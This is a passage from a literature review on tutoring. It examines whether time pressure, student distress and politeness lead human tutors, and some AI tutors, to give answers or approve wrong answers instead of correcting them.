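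As a result, a student can sincerely ask for guidance and still be happy for the tutor to find the bug, even though finding it is often the step the student was meant to learn. A tutor who says "your loop runs one time too many" and then patiently helps the student rewrite the condition may think of this as scaffolding, and the student may agree. But if the student could have found the faulty loop with a hint, the tutor gave the answer.

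Lim and colleagues worry that this makes the queue longer and each session shorter, because students who never learn to find their own errors have to come back. Krause-Levy and colleagues saw something like this in their recordings, where some students began by reporting what the last tutor had told them and showed little sign of having tried anything since. Nobody has measured how much of the demand for tutors arises this way.

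One of the 15 students said that they got better help when few people were waiting, and that at busy times tutors shifted from gradual advice towards an immediate answer or correction. This is the most direct testimony in these studies for the time-pressure explanation, but it is one person's impression, and the student may also have asked for help differently at busy times.

A shortage of time is hard to rule out as the reason tutors give answers, because queues are longest in the day or two before a deadline, when students also most want the answer. If researchers matched recordings with queue records and found more answer-giving on busy days, they still could not tell whether tutors were responding to the queue or to the student they were helping. They would need to compare the same tutor in busy and quiet hours equally close to a deadline. Krause-Levy and colleagues suggested using queue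 data in future work, but the later studies of programming tutors described here did not use it.

*A Replication Study on Student Expectations on CS Tutors* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that students elsewhere had largely the same expectations as those in Lim and colleagues' study. The researchers held 23 interviews at four institutions, and each interviewer came from a different institution than the student so that the student could speak more freely. Students expected tutors to act as "solutionists", diagnosticians and facilitators, which leaves a tutor with several jobs to do in a few minutes.

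### A solution button without a queue

Researchers can use an AI assistant to see what students choose when no tutor is in a hurry. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, gave one to students on a large introductory programming course at a university in the Australasian region. By default, it explained ideas and helped with debugging but had instructions not to provide code. After starting a chat, students could press a "See Solution" button to remove this restriction. They had about a week to complete three short tasks, and the instructor told them they could use any feature.

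Of the 885 students who took part, 50% pressed the button on at least one task and 14% did so on all three. Those who used it every time averaged 66 on the course's supervised tests, compared with 73 for those who never used it. Many students explained their choice in writing. They most often said they were stuck or wanted to check their work, but some said they had left the lab until late and had no time to do it properly.

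The records of what students did show little effect of the deadline. Half of the students who started on the last day used the button, the same proportion as among those who started six days earlier. Only the 54 students who started on the first day stood out, at 35%. The differences across all the dates were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.55).

The weakest quarter of students made 52% of their requests for solutions on the final day, compared with 8% for the strongest quarter. But the weakest quarter also submitted 52% of their code that day, so their share of last-day requests reflects when they worked more than how the deadline affected their choices.

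The task itself seems to have mattered more. Students asked for the solution on 39% of attempts at the first task, writing a function that detects prime numbers, and on 38% of attempts at the third, fixing code that summed the values around a point in a grid. They asked on only 17% of attempts at the second task, which contained a single faulty loop.

Kapoor and colleagues' results do not rule out an effect of deadlines. The tasks were worth about 0.1% of the course grade, so missing one would have had very little effect, whereas the students Lim and colleagues interviewed were thinking of assignments that could damage their grades. The day a student starts is also only a rough guide to how rushed they are. Finally, the restricted assistant did not automatically receive the text of the problem, while the version behind the button did, which may have pushed some frustrated students towards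 the solution.

Even so, the gap between what students wrote and what they did is a reason to be cautious about tutors' explanations too. A student can honestly remember pressing the button because time was short, but students with a week to spare pressed it about as often. Tutors who blame the queue may be right, or they may be citing the most noticeable part of a session in which they would have given the answer anyway. The study also shows that an unhurried tutor would still get many requests for answers, because half the students asked for one from software that nobody else was waiting to use.

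### Experiments on teachers under pressure

Stronger evidence about cause and effect comes from experiments in which psychologists deliberately put teachers under pressure to get results, though not to hurry. The experiments tested whether this made teachers more controlling, which Reeve (2009) defines as pressing students to think, feel or behave in a specific way. The opposite is supporting a student's autonomy. Controlling teaching overlaps with answer-giving but is not the same thing, since a teacher can order a student to keep trying without giving any help.

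In 1982, Edward Deci and four colleagues told some teachers that they were responsible for their students meeting performance standards, and told others that there were no such standards. The teachers with standards to meet talked more, criticised more, gave more commands and allowed students less choice. Because the researchers controlled which teachers were given standards, the experiment supports a causal claim, unlike the tutoring recordings.

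The effect on students resembles the later results with GPT Base, the chatbot that raised practice scores and lowered exam scores in Turkey. *Controlling Teaching Strategies* (Flink, Boggiano and Barrett, 1990) reports that students with controlling teachers in the 1982 experiment solved more problems during the session, but students with the other teachers solved more without help. The controlling teachers had given so much instruction, including hints, that it was unclear how much of their students' success was the students' own.

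Flink and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two by testing children after the teacher had stopped helping. They recruited 15 teachers of nine- and ten-year-olds and 267 of their pupils from seven schools in Colorado. They told eight teachers to ensure that the children performed well, adding that this was a teacher's responsibility and that the children should do well if someone tested them. They told the other seven simply to help the children learn. Each teacher then spent ten minutes with each small group, working on anagrams and on putting pictures in order to tell a story.

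Afterwards, an experimenter who did not know what the teacher had heard gave the children new problems of both kinds and a spatial puzzle that nobody had taught them. Children whose teachers were under pressure scored lower overall (an average of 3.97 against 4.45), on the anagrams (1.82 against 2.42) and on the spatial puzzle (4.39 against 4.74). They also scored lower on the picture stories, but that difference was not statistically significant.

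The harm appeared only among children whose teachers were both under pressure and controlling. This fits the idea that telling a student what to do is not harmful in itself, and that the reasons behind it can change how a teacher does it or how a student takes it. But the comparison rests on video ratings of only 13 teachers, six of them under pressure, so it needs repeating. Flink and colleagues also attribute the result to children losing a sense of control over their own work, rather than to early answers sparing them the thinking.

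The 1982 procedure is closer to a tutoring session than Flink and colleagues' experiment, in which teachers worked with about five children at a time on puzzles unrelated to a course. In *What Teachers Say and Do to Support Students' Autonomy*, Reeve and Jang (2006) used the 1982 procedure with 72 pairs of trainee teachers, and one person in each pair taught the other for ten minutes. Flink and colleagues also mention a 1975 study by Garbarino in which controlling tutors often gave students the answers. That study connects this research to tutoring more directly, but it does not show that pressure made those tutors controlling.

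The source of the pressure is harder to match. Reeve's review describes pressures on teachers from above, from below and from within. The experimenters applied pressure from above, as a head teacher might, while pressure from a queue or a pleading student comes from below. A programming tutor may feel both, if the department wants short queues and the student wants working code. Success then looks like a program that runs, and the fastest way to get one is to give the student the solution. The pressured teachers in Colorado had been told to expect a more demanding result, that children could do well on a test, and their pupils still did worse.

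Experiments on tutoring have also varied how many students share a tutor, which is another way to limit the time a tutor has for each student. *Five Years of Tutoring Research*, a brief from Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator, reports that one-to-one tutoring often produces the largest gains, though groups of two to four students can also benefit. This suggests that students can learn less when they share a tutor's attention. It does not show that they learn less because the tutor gives more answers, since a tutor with three students may also have less chance to notice what each of them has misunderstood.

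## What do human tutors do when a learner is upset?

An upset student puts pressure on a tutor even when nobody else is waiting. Tutors might give more answers to anxious or frustrated students, because giving the answer is often the quickest way to end the upset. No study found for this report compares how often tutors give the answer to distressed students and to calm students who are just as stuck. The closest research is on how tutors respond to students who sound unsure, and how teachers respond to students who have done badly.

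Students in recorded sessions seldom say they are upset, which makes it harder to study how tutors respond. *Hedged Responses and Expressions of Affect in Human/Human and Human/Computer Tutorial Interactions* (Bhatt, Evens and Argamon, 2004) reports on sessions in which two physiology professors tutored 25 first-year medical students by typed message, for about an hour each. The students apologised 18 times, but said they were confused only 8 times and that they were having difficulty only twice. They were paid volunteers, and typing hides tone of voice. *What Are You Feeling?* (Lehman, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) looked at expert tutoring where more was at stake and found significant levels of anxiety and frustration, along with confusion and happiness.

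### Complete answers after unsure replies

*Using Bigrams to Identify Relationships Between Student Certainness States and Tutor Responses* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2005) comes closest to a direct measurement. One tutor taught physics to 14 university students over 128 sessions, speaking to them from behind a partition. An annotator labelled everything the students said as certain, uncertain, mixed, or neutral. The researchers then counted what the tutor did next, including how often the tutor gave the complete answer.

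| What the student's turn sounded like | Turns | Tutor then gave the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 816 | 97 (11.9%) |
| Certain or mixed | 1,336 | 108 (8.1%) |
| Neutral | 2,769 | 103 (3.7%) |

The tutor gave 97 complete answers after uncertain turns, compared with about 51 expected if the student's certainty had made no difference. This comparison overstates the effect because many neutral turns are just a student saying "mm-k", which leaves the tutor nothing to correct. The gap is much smaller when uncertain turns are compared only with turns that sounded certain or mixed.

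Even that gap may have little to do with emotion, because students who sound unsure are also wrong more often. Bhatt and colleagues found that 58% of hedged answers were correct, compared with 80% of the others. Forbes-Riley and Litman counted a tutor's complete answer only when it followed a student reply that was wrong, incomplete or unclear, and they did not separate the effect of being wrong from the effect of sounding unsure. If their students resembled Bhatt's medical students, the difference in errors would be more than enough to explain the difference in how often tutors gave complete answers.

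One of their excerpts shows how hard such cases are to judge. A man in a falling lift lets go of his keys, and the tutor asks what the fall implies about how the man and the keys move. The student says hesitantly that gravity is the only force on them. The tutor agrees but points out that the question was about motion. Still hesitant, the student says that the man and the keys move in the same direction and are "constant". The tutor then says they are also in free fall. This could easily be good teaching, since the tutor had asked twice and the student had tried twice.

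Forbes-Riley and Litman saw the pattern as a skill worth copying. They suggested that a computer tutor could give the complete answer when a student sounded unsure, but said they did not know whether this would help students learn. The human tutor's students improved from an average of 42% on the first test to 72% on the last, but that is not evidence that this habit helped. The counts also don't show whether human tutors are using good judgement or giving in when they respond this way to uncertain replies, so a designer who copies them could be copying either.

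About ten years earlier, the two physiology professors had decided to stop commenting on students' hedges, which they thought reflected how a person talks more than real confusion. When they believed a student was in real distress, they responded with help and encouragement. This approach seems sensible, but "help" could mean anything from a hint to the whole solution.

### How expert tutors handle discouragement

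The psychologist Mark Lepper and his colleagues spent years studying unusually good tutors of primary-school mathematics. *Motivational techniques of expert human tutors* (1993) draws on sessions about carrying in addition, word problems and two mathematical computer games, and on interviews in which the tutors reviewed a session and explained what they had done. For *Scaffolding techniques of expert human tutors* (1997), Lepper, Drake and O'Donnell-Johnson taped several dozen experienced tutors in sessions of 30 to 60 minutes.

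In *The wisdom of practice* (2002), Lepper and Woolverton describe the best of these tutors as keeping track of what the student understands and, at the same time, how confident and engaged the student is. According to the abstract reproduced by MARIO Education, a teacher-training organisation, they identified the best tutors by looking for people who had visibly improved both learning and motivation in several students. They compared these tutors with less experienced ones and with equally experienced but less successful ones.

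The choice of what to do next is easy when both readings agree. A student who understands the work and feels confident can have a harder problem. It is harder when a student needs to find an error but is already discouraged, and this is where a tutor might be expected to give in. UBC's *INSPIRE*, a summary of the 2002 chapter from the University of British Columbia, lists what the best tutors tended to do:

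- They got to know the student early, sympathised with difficulties and showed that they expected the student to succeed.
- They put more than 90% of their remarks as questions, and gave a series of increasingly specific hints instead of the answer.
- They told students that a problem was hard, which gave the student an excuse for failing and made success worth more.
- They let small errors go if the student could still reach the right answer, but sometimes chose a later problem to deal with them.

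The 90% figure needs some caution because many of the questions were leading, and a question can be so leading that it amounts to question-narrowing. The tutors also gave students a sense of control, partly by complying with their requests. But when a discouraged student requests the answer, the tutor can comply only by breaking another of these habits, and the summary does not resolve this conflict.

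Lepper's research shows that good tutors can be warm and still make students do the work. It is much weaker evidence about tutors in general, because he and his colleagues sought out exceptional ones. It also doesn't show that warmth made these tutors effective, since they knew the subject well and could predict students' mistakes.

### What sympathy can tell a student

Experiments on teachers' reactions to failure suggest why kindness can backfire. In *Communicated Sympathy and Anger to Black and White Children* (1984), Sandra Graham had children fail at a puzzle task while an experimenter reacted with sympathy, anger or neither. Children who met with sympathy were more likely to blame their failure on a lack of ability, while those who met with anger tended to blame a lack of effort. These conclusions make sense, because people feel sorry for someone who can't do a task and get angry with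 someone who could have done it but didn't try.

Rattan, Good and Dweck (2012), in *It's ok — Not everyone can be good at math*, asked which teachers offer this kind of comfort and how it affects students. They suspected that it comes from teachers who believe mathematical ability is fixed. They had 95 undergraduates read an article presenting expert evidence either that this ability is mostly genetic or that it mostly results from effort. The undergraduates then imagined teaching a twelve- or thirteen-year-old who had scored 65% on the first test of the year.

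Those who had read that ability is fixed attributed 42% of the result to a lack of mathematical intelligence, compared with 26% in the other group. They were also more willing to console the student, for instance by explaining that some people just aren't "math people" (3.7 against 2.62 on an eight-point scale). They were slightly more willing to do things like setting less homework (2.79 against 2.45), though this difference was only borderline significant. All four averages are in the "unlikely" half of the scale, so the article made people less reluctant to lower their demands, but they were still unlikely to do so.

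A further study found the same pattern among 41 doctoral students, nearly all of whom had taught undergraduates in computer science, mathematics or statistics. It measured participants' existing beliefs instead of changing them. The more a participant thought of ability as fixed, the more they favoured consoling an imagined student who had failed one test, or talking to the student about dropping the class.

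These instructors were inclined to ask less of the student because they thought the student was less capable, not because they were giving in to pressure. They had only read about a low mark, and nobody had pleaded or cried. A tutor who eases off when a student is upset may also be taking the distress as a sign of low ability. Training such a tutor to withstand pressure would not address the problem, because the tutor does not feel pressured.

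In the last study, Rattan and colleagues asked 54 university students to imagine getting 65% on a calculus test and then meeting the professor. In all three versions, the professor called them talented in general, said "I really care" and offered to stay in contact. Two versions added to this.

| What the professor added | Motivation (1 to 7) | Final grade the student expected |
|---|---|---|
| Not everyone is a "math person"; fewer questions in class and easier tasks | 3.33 | about 71% |
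| Change how you study and consider a tutor; more questions in class and harder tasks | 5.26 | about 81% |
| Nothing | 4.45 | about 78% |

The grades are approximate because the students answered on a five-point scale. Students who imagined the comforting professor also thought the professor expected less of them and saw their ability as fixed.

The caring words alone did no such damage, which suggests that the harm came from what the comforting professor added. That professor both remarked on ability and planned to make the work easier, and the experiment cannot show which of these discouraged the students. Setting easier tasks for two weeks without mentioning "math people" might do no harm. The students also only imagined the conversation, and the researchers measured how well they expected to do rather than their actual performance.

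### When easing off is right

Tutors can also be too quick to treat confusion as distress. D'Mello and Graesser (2014), in *Confusion*, describe confusion as what people feel when new information contradicts or doesn't fit what they already believe. It is mildly unpleasant but a normal part of working on anything difficult, so a student who frowns at a page may be working just as the tutor hoped.

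In *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014), D'Mello, Graesser and two colleagues tested whether confusion can help students learn. Students discussed the merits of scientific studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. In some discussions the characters contradicted each other, and the human student had to decide who was right. The contradictions improved later test scores only for the students they confused. The researchers argue that confusion helps only if the student can manage and eventually resolve it.

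This fits the physics tutoring that VanLehn and colleagues analysed, but it doesn't apply to confusion that goes on too long. Among students using educational software, short spells of confusion that the student resolved have been associated with better learning, and prolonged ones with worse. Weaker students probably stay confused for longer anyway, so the prolonged confusion may not have caused the worse learning. Still, a student who has run out of ideas gains little from another ten minutes of frustration, so making the question easier at that point isn't necessarily giving in. The tutor has to judge whether the student is still making progress, and how upset the student looks is only a rough guide to that.

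Markel, the programming tutor who kept notes on her sessions, found that some students became agitated when they realised they had misunderstood more than they thought. She would go back to the last point where the student had felt comfortable, which she called a "checkpoint", wait until the student was calm, and work forward again to the part that had caused the trouble. The student gets an easier task for a few minutes but still has to face the hard one, whereas tutors who narrow the question don't go back to the hard task.

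Markel and Guo's account also shows how a student's distress affects the tutor. When a student became agitated, Markel sometimes got flustered and lost confidence that she could help. She could usually tell that agitated students wanted to understand the problem, but some were agitated because they wanted the solution, and they would interrupt her explanations or ask leading questions to get it. A flustered tutor has to tell these two groups apart on the spot. Markel also might skip her usual follow-up conversation if a student seemed exhausted once the program worked. Skipping it would count as giving in if the student could still have learned something from it.

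### Comfort that leaves the work in place

Markel gave a lot of reassurance without doing the student's work. She tried to keep a straight face when code was a mess. If a program needed rewriting, she guided the student through replacing it a piece at a time and never told them to start over. Afterwards she would say that the bug had been hard, and if students asked, she told them how long the same assignment had taken her.

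Lepper's tutors also told students that the task was hard, and D'Mello and his colleagues built the same idea into a computer tutor called Affective AutoTutor. According to The Hechinger Report, the program's messages always attribute the learner's feelings to the material, never to the learner. A confused student might read that some of the material can be confusing, and that they should keep going because they will get it. The comforting professor in the calculus experiment instead attributed the difficulty to the student.

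Tutors can therefore comfort a learner without lowering their demands, and skilled tutors often do. However, VanLehn concludes that the effect of tutors' motivational remarks on learning is unclear, and cites an analysis of hundreds of feedback experiments in which praise had a small negative effect. The best tutors Lepper studied used explicit praise sparingly, especially praise of the person.

In the invented algebra lesson, the tutor could have responded to the groan by saying that a lot of people make mistakes with brackets, and still let the student use a hint to find the error.

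## Do politeness and the wish to be liked weaken correction?

Correcting a student can feel awkward even when the student isn't upset. People seldom correct someone they barely know, and when they have to disagree, they usually find something to agree with first. A tutor with the same habits may let a mistake pass, or correct it so gently that the student doesn't notice. Since the early 1990s, tutoring researchers have suspected that ordinary politeness explains much of the false agreement they record.

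### Why correction threatens face

Most of this research relies on a theory by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who compared English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, and found the same kinds of politeness in all three. They built on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the self-image a person wants others to respect. In their theory, everyone wants approval (positive face) and freedom to act without interference (negative face). A face-threatening act is anything a speaker does that goes against one of these wishes, such as criticism, which threatens positive face, or an order, which threatens negative face.

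*Pragmatics and Pedagogy* (Person, Kreuz and colleagues, 1995) applies the theory to tutoring. In their account, an act is more threatening when the two people are socially distant, when one has more power than the other, and when the act imposes a lot on the hearer. A lawyer who questions a widow about her husband's affairs scores high on all three. Person and colleagues think distance and power are both fairly high in most tutoring, because the tutor and student don't know each other and the tutor is in charge. That leaves the degree of imposition to vary from one remark to the next.

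A tutor can hardly teach without threatening the student's face. "That's wrong" threatens positive face, and "do that line again" threatens negative face. Even "do you understand?" is a small threat, since the honest answer may be no. But a student who comes for help with algebra expects to hear about mistakes, so a correction may hurt less from a tutor than from a stranger.

Speakers can reduce the threat by stressing agreement and goodwill, by playing down what they are asking for ("I just want to ask..."), or by dropping a hint and leaving the hearer to interpret it. They can also avoid the remark altogether, as Madaio, Cassell and Ogan (2017) point out in *I think you just got mixed up*. Under this theory, a tutor can be polite either by correcting a mistake gently or by not correcting it, but only the second is certain to leave the student with the mistake.

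The wish to be liked differs slightly from politeness, because it concerns how the student sees the tutor. A tutor who tells a student they are wrong risks both hurting the student and losing the student's good opinion. The invented student who said "Please say it's right" was appealing to both motives. Krause-Levy and colleagues suggested that programming tutors might give answers to fellow students because they wanted to be liked, but did not test this. The studies of politeness don't separate the two motives, because they record what tutors said and not whose feelings the tutors had in mind.

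### Three exchanges from Memphis

Person and colleagues looked for politeness in two sets of transcripts from Memphis, which overlap with the recordings that Graesser and colleagues used to describe the five-step pattern. One set came from research-methods sessions with 27 undergraduates, who attended as a course requirement, so the group was not limited to struggling students. The other came from sessions with 13 seventh graders whom algebra teachers had chosen because they were struggling.

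One research-methods tutor asked what type of scale a variable used. The four types are nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio. The student wanted a moment to think, then said they didn't know. The tutor told them to try and offered "Nominal or...?" The student correctly answered ordinal. But students usually learn the types in that order, and another Memphis tutor taught the initials as the French word *noir*. Anyone who remembers the list can supply the word after "nominal" without knowing what an ordinal scale is. The tutor's hint is an example of question-narrowing, and Person and colleagues warn that a tutor who does this regularly may never ask the student anything difficult.

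In a different session, the tutor asked what an inferential statistic is, and the student said it gives information about something that will or could happen. That is wrong, because inferential statistics let a researcher generalise from a sample to a population and aren't specifically about the future. The tutor's reply began with "Also" and went on to mention repeated surveys. A student who hears "also" will reasonably conclude that their answer was right. Person and colleagues would have preferred "No", followed by the correct definition. Their version removes the false agreement, but it also tells the student the whole answer when a question about samples might have been enough.

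In the algebra example, the tutor explained FOIL (first, outside, inside, last), a method American schools teach for multiplying out two brackets. The student then described a different method, which didn't work, according to Person and colleagues. The tutor said "Right", called it "one way to do it", and added that most people prefer FOIL. The student could therefore go on using the wrong method, believing it was merely less common.

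Each exchange has an explanation that doesn't involve politeness. The tutor who said "also" may not have recognised the mistake, as Person and colleagues acknowledge. The algebra student was mumbling, so that tutor may not have followed the method well enough to judge it. The tutor who offered "nominal" may have wanted to keep things moving. All three tutors were also inexperienced.

Person and colleagues chose these exchanges to illustrate an idea. They did not count how often tutors used each politeness strategy or relate the strategies to what students learned. They thought it was too early to count, partly because the same remark can fit several categories. They make a good case that politeness can produce false agreement, but they do not show how often this happens.

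Person and colleagues also had the impression that the research-methods tutors relied on politeness more than the algebra tutors, which they attribute to the subject. An algebra answer such as "five" is clearly right or wrong, but a student who says that a research design is "less powerful" may half understand it. A polite tutor can find something to agree with in a vague answer. Vague answers are also harder to judge, so some of the apparent tact may have been uncertainty about whether the student was wrong. The research-methods tutors were also graduate students, older than the high school students who taught algebra, and Person and colleagues could not rule out this difference as the reason.

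### How often tutors approved of poor answers

Graesser (1993), in *Dialogue Patterns and Feedback Mechanisms during Naturalistic Tutoring*, sorted students' answers in 44 of the research-methods sessions by quality and tallied the tutor's immediate feedback.

| Student's answer | Tutor gave positive feedback | Tutor gave negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Contained errors | 31% | 15% |
| Vague or missing | 45% | 4% |
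| Partly correct | 51% | 2% |
| Completely correct | 62% | 1% |

After vague answers, tutors gave positive feedback about eleven times as often as negative feedback, although about half of these answers received neither. After answers with errors, they gave positive feedback twice as often as negative.

A student could learn little from these tutors' approval, which was only twice as likely after a completely correct answer as after a wrong one. Negative feedback was far more reliable because it was fifteen times as likely after an error as after a correct answer, but the tutors gave none after 85% of the answers with errors. Students couldn't rely on a pause to signal a mistake either, because the tutors hesitated no more after errors than after good answers.

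When a student made an error, the tutors usually slipped the correct information into what they said next without pointing out the error. Graesser thinks the students may often not have realised they had made a mistake. This practice combines answer-giving with false agreement, because the tutor gives the answer and hides that the student needed it. It also removes the impasse, which was when most of the learning happened in VanLehn and colleagues' physics sessions.

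Graesser offers two possible reasons why the tutors gave so little negative feedback. They may have been following the rules of polite conversation, or they may have feared that criticism would make students less willing to talk. The second reason has more to do with teaching than with being liked, since tutors learn most about what students know from their answers. Some of the approval after vague answers was probably meant to encourage students to continue, because these tutors often said "uh-huh" and waited for more. Approval after a plain error is harder to explain this way. The sessions involved only three tutors, so one person's habits could have changed the percentages considerably, but Graesser reports that most of the study's findings also held in the algebra sessions.

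### Hedging between friends and strangers

If politeness is the reason tutors hold back, they should hold back more with people they don't know. Madaio and colleagues could test this because six of their 12 pairs of students were friends and six were strangers. The students were 12 to 15 years old and met for an hour a week over five weeks, taking turns teaching each other to solve linear equations. The tutor had an instruction sheet for teaching the problems.

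Madaio and colleagues expected strangers to give less negative feedback than friends, but found no significant difference. Strangers gave more positive feedback (17% of their tutoring remarks, compared with 8% among friends), although their partners didn't solve significantly more problems. Strangers also commented less often on whether their partner understood (3% compared with 5%). They seem to have been more reluctant to raise doubts about understanding, but no less willing to say that an answer was wrong. The extra praise may not have hidden any mistakes, because the researchers defined positive feedback as approval of correct answers and steps.

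They also recorded how tutors softened their remarks with hedges ("just", "actually", "I think"), vague endings ("or something") and apologies. Person and colleagues had warned that such indirectness makes a tutor's meaning unclear, particularly in a subject like algebra. But when tutor and student were strangers, students whose tutors hedged more of their instructions ("I would probably subtract the sixteen") attempted and solved more problems. Those whose tutors hedged more of their comments on understanding ("you just got mixed up") improved more from the test before the first session to the test after the last, though this result was borderline significant. When tutor and student were friends, hedging made no detectable difference.

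This is roughly what Brown and Levinson's theory predicts, since a friend has less reason to take a blunt instruction as an insult. Madaio and colleagues cite earlier research in which teasing and rude challenges were associated with more learning between friends and less between strangers. They also found that the more confident tutors were the ones who hedged with partners they weren't close to. If hedging were mainly a sign of doubt about the mathematics, the less confident tutors should have hedged more.

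Hedging may also encourage students to think aloud. In pairs rated low in rapport by people who watched 30-second clips, students explained their own steps three times as often after a hedged instruction as after a direct one. Such explanations were rare in both cases, however, at 0.7% and 0.2%.

The study is small, with only six pairs of strangers, and those tutors hedged about 2% of their instructions. Nobody told the tutors to hedge, so those who did may have been more attentive in other ways that helped their partners. The analysis of learning covered hedged instructions and hedged comments on understanding, but not hedged feedback such as "Oh, no, actually, it's not", so it doesn't show whether a softened correction works as well as a blunt one. That example, from the researchers' list of indirect feedback, shows that a correction can be hedged and still be clear.

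Some of the same researchers want to build software that can be tactful in this way. *You might think about slightly revising the title* (2023) describes a program that detects hedges in peer tutoring, as a step towards a tutoring program that produces them.

### Polite software tutors

Software lets researchers vary a tutor's politeness while keeping everything else the same, which is hard to do with a human tutor. Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2005) tested politeness strategies in an on-screen tutor in *Experimental Evaluation of Polite Interaction Tactics for Pedagogical Agents*, and Wang, Johnson and Mayer gave a fuller account in 2008. The experiments used a "Wizard of Oz" arrangement, in which a person secretly operates part of a seemingly automatic program. Some learners received polite feedback and others received direct feedback that took no account of face. Those who received polite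 feedback learned more, which the researchers called the politeness effect, and the advantage was larger among people who said they preferred indirect feedback.

A second experiment found less of an effect. In *The Politeness Effect in an Intelligent Foreign Language Tutoring System*, Wang and Johnson randomly assigned 61 adults to polite or direct feedback during two hours of learning Iraqi Arabic from a program for military personnel. In the 50 usable sessions, the two groups had similar overall quiz scores (7.08 for polite feedback, 6.56 for direct). The polite group scored higher on questions requiring spoken answers (5.08 against 3.64) and gained more confidence in their ability to learn the language. They did slightly but not significantly worse on multiple-choice questions. Spoken answers are closer to the course's purpose, but with three kinds of question, one favourable result could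 easily be due to chance.

Both versions of the program corrected the learner, but they worded the correction differently. The direct program might respond to a wrong translation with "No", the correct meaning of the phrase, and an instruction to try again. The polite program would remark that people usually find the question hard, give the same correct meaning, and suggest another try. Neither experiment tested a tutor that was too polite to mention the error, so even a large politeness effect would not be evidence for false agreement.

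The effect was hard to reproduce in schools. McLaren, DeLeeuw and Mayer's *Polite web-based intelligent tutors* (2011) compared polite hints, such as "Let's convert the units of the first item", with direct ones, such as "Convert the units of the first item now", among 132 high school students. Politeness made no overall difference on an immediate or a later test. An earlier laboratory study had found that politeness helped students who started with little knowledge, but it did not help such students here. Wang and Johnson mention that a previous classroom attempt by McLaren had also failed to reproduce the effect.

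McLaren and colleagues did find that politeness benefited the students who made the most errors while using the program. This would make sense if politeness works through feedback on mistakes, because students who make few mistakes see little of it. But the researchers identified this group by its performance during the lesson, and the wording of the hints might have affected that performance. The finding is therefore worth testing in another experiment but is weak evidence on its own.

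Outside the laboratory, a teenager doing chemistry or algebra for a grade may barely notice whether a program says "let's". It is also unclear whether a program can threaten anyone's face. The politeness experiments assumed that people respond socially to software, much as they do to other people. *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots* (2025) supports this assumption for more recent technology, reporting that users treat a chatbot's politeness much like a person's. Neagu and colleagues suspected that students dismiss chatbots easily because nobody is there to judge them. Both could be true, since a student might appreciate a chatbot's kind words and still feel free to ignore its questions.

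These experiments give little reason to think that polite wording harms learning. The best results favour it, and the classroom study found no overall difference. But the experiments are weak grounds for making a tutor more polite.

### Fourteen thousand online sessions

Human tutors' politeness may also change during a session. Lin, Raković and colleagues (2024), in *On the role of politeness in online human–human tutoring*, used software to score politeness in more than 14,000 online conversations. The tutors were paid adults who taught mathematics one to one in on-demand sessions of about half an hour. In sessions where the student solved the problem, tutors tended to be very polite at first and then become more direct.

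This pattern fits the theory, because two people are less distant after working together for twenty minutes than when they started. A tutor who spends the opening minutes putting the student at ease might then need to soften instructions less. Madaio and colleagues found a similar pattern between people, where friends needed less tact than strangers.

But the outcome was whether the student solved the problem, which is a poor measure of whether the tutor gave in. A tutor who becomes more direct might be saying "no, check the sign in the second line" or might be telling the student what to write. Either would help the student finish, and the Turkish experiment with GPT Base showed that finishing practice problems can be a poor sign of learning. Students' behaviour could also have changed the tutors' tone. Students who solved their problems were more polite at the beginning and end of the session,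 and it is easier to be direct with a student who is friendly and making progress.

Lin and colleagues concluded that politeness could not adequately predict students' performance without other information, such as the feelings expressed in the conversation.

### Polite wording and missing corrections

Politeness and correction are easier to tell apart in research that scores them separately. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) analysed 2,444 replies to students' mistakes in 296 mathematics conversations. Expert tutors and seven language models had replied to the same mistakes, and novice tutors had replied to only some of them. People had rated each reply on whether it identified the mistake, showed where it was, gave guidance and made clear what to do next. Software then estimated how polite each reply was and whether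 it pressed the student to reconsider the answer.

Politer replies received slightly lower ratings when the other features were equal, but the difference was only about a quarter as large as the advantage of replies that pressed for accuracy. When Abdulsalam and Aroyehun analysed the four ratings separately, politer replies scored lower only on making clear what to do next. Politeness had no detectable connection with whether the reply identified the mistake or showed where it was. These findings also matter for AI tutors because the language models were all politer than the expert humans.

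These results are tentative because the software's estimates of pressing for accuracy agreed only weakly with human judgements, and nobody measured whether students learned from the replies. Still, they suggest that the trouble with a polite reply is more often what it leaves out than how it sounds. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun contrast "That is a good try", which contains nothing a student can use, with a reply that has more praise but is also a better correction, because it praises the student for working step by step and then points to the final calculation.

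*Brief but Impactful* (2026) describes a similar weakness in human tutors' short visits to students learning online. It compares visits that greatly increased students' engagement with visits that did not. Tutors often said something like "Excellent" without adding a question, prompt or worked step, which left students without direction. In the successful visits, tutors more often gave the student a clear next step. Greater engagement doesn't necessarily mean more learning, and some of those next steps came close to telling the student what to write, but praise alone clearly did little.

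Some of the indirect tutors in Memphis look better when judged by what the student could learn from the exchange. One student had drawn a graph without labelling the axes. The tutor said the numbers were right and asked whether she would do anything else before finishing. She suggested drawing a line. The tutor then asked her to imagine seeing the graph for the first time, and she noticed the missing labels. Person and colleagues criticise the tutor for wasting time with such indirectness. The lost time matters, but the tutor never accepted the unfinished graph, and the student found the omission herself. By contrast, the student who heard that a faulty method was "one way to do it" had no way of finding out that it was faulty.

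A clear correction can also be very polite. In an algebra session on fractions, a student wanted to copy the method from an earlier problem, and the tutor replied, "Well, um, actually, no, no, you couldn't do that. Sorry." *Managing Face Threats and Instructions in Online Tutoring* (Brummernhenrich and Jucks, 2013) suggests that tutors may neglect direct negative feedback to avoid threatening a student's face, but this tutor gave it and softened it with hesitation and an apology.

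Person and colleagues suggest that the tutor and student agree on some rules before the session, though they did not test this. The tutor would tell the student to expect to hear when an answer is wrong, to be tested on their understanding, and to do much of the work. A student who has heard this has less reason to take a "no" personally. The rules might also help the tutor, who would find it more awkward to keep quiet about a mistake after promising to point mistakes out.

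Tutors need the same firmness when a student claims to understand. One Memphis tutor asked a seventh grader whether they had any trouble with word problems. The student said not really, and said no when the tutor asked again. In ordinary conversation it would be rude to keep doubting someone's word, but the tutor said, "Let's just do one of them," and read out a problem about two people's earnings. The student then admitted they couldn't write the equations.

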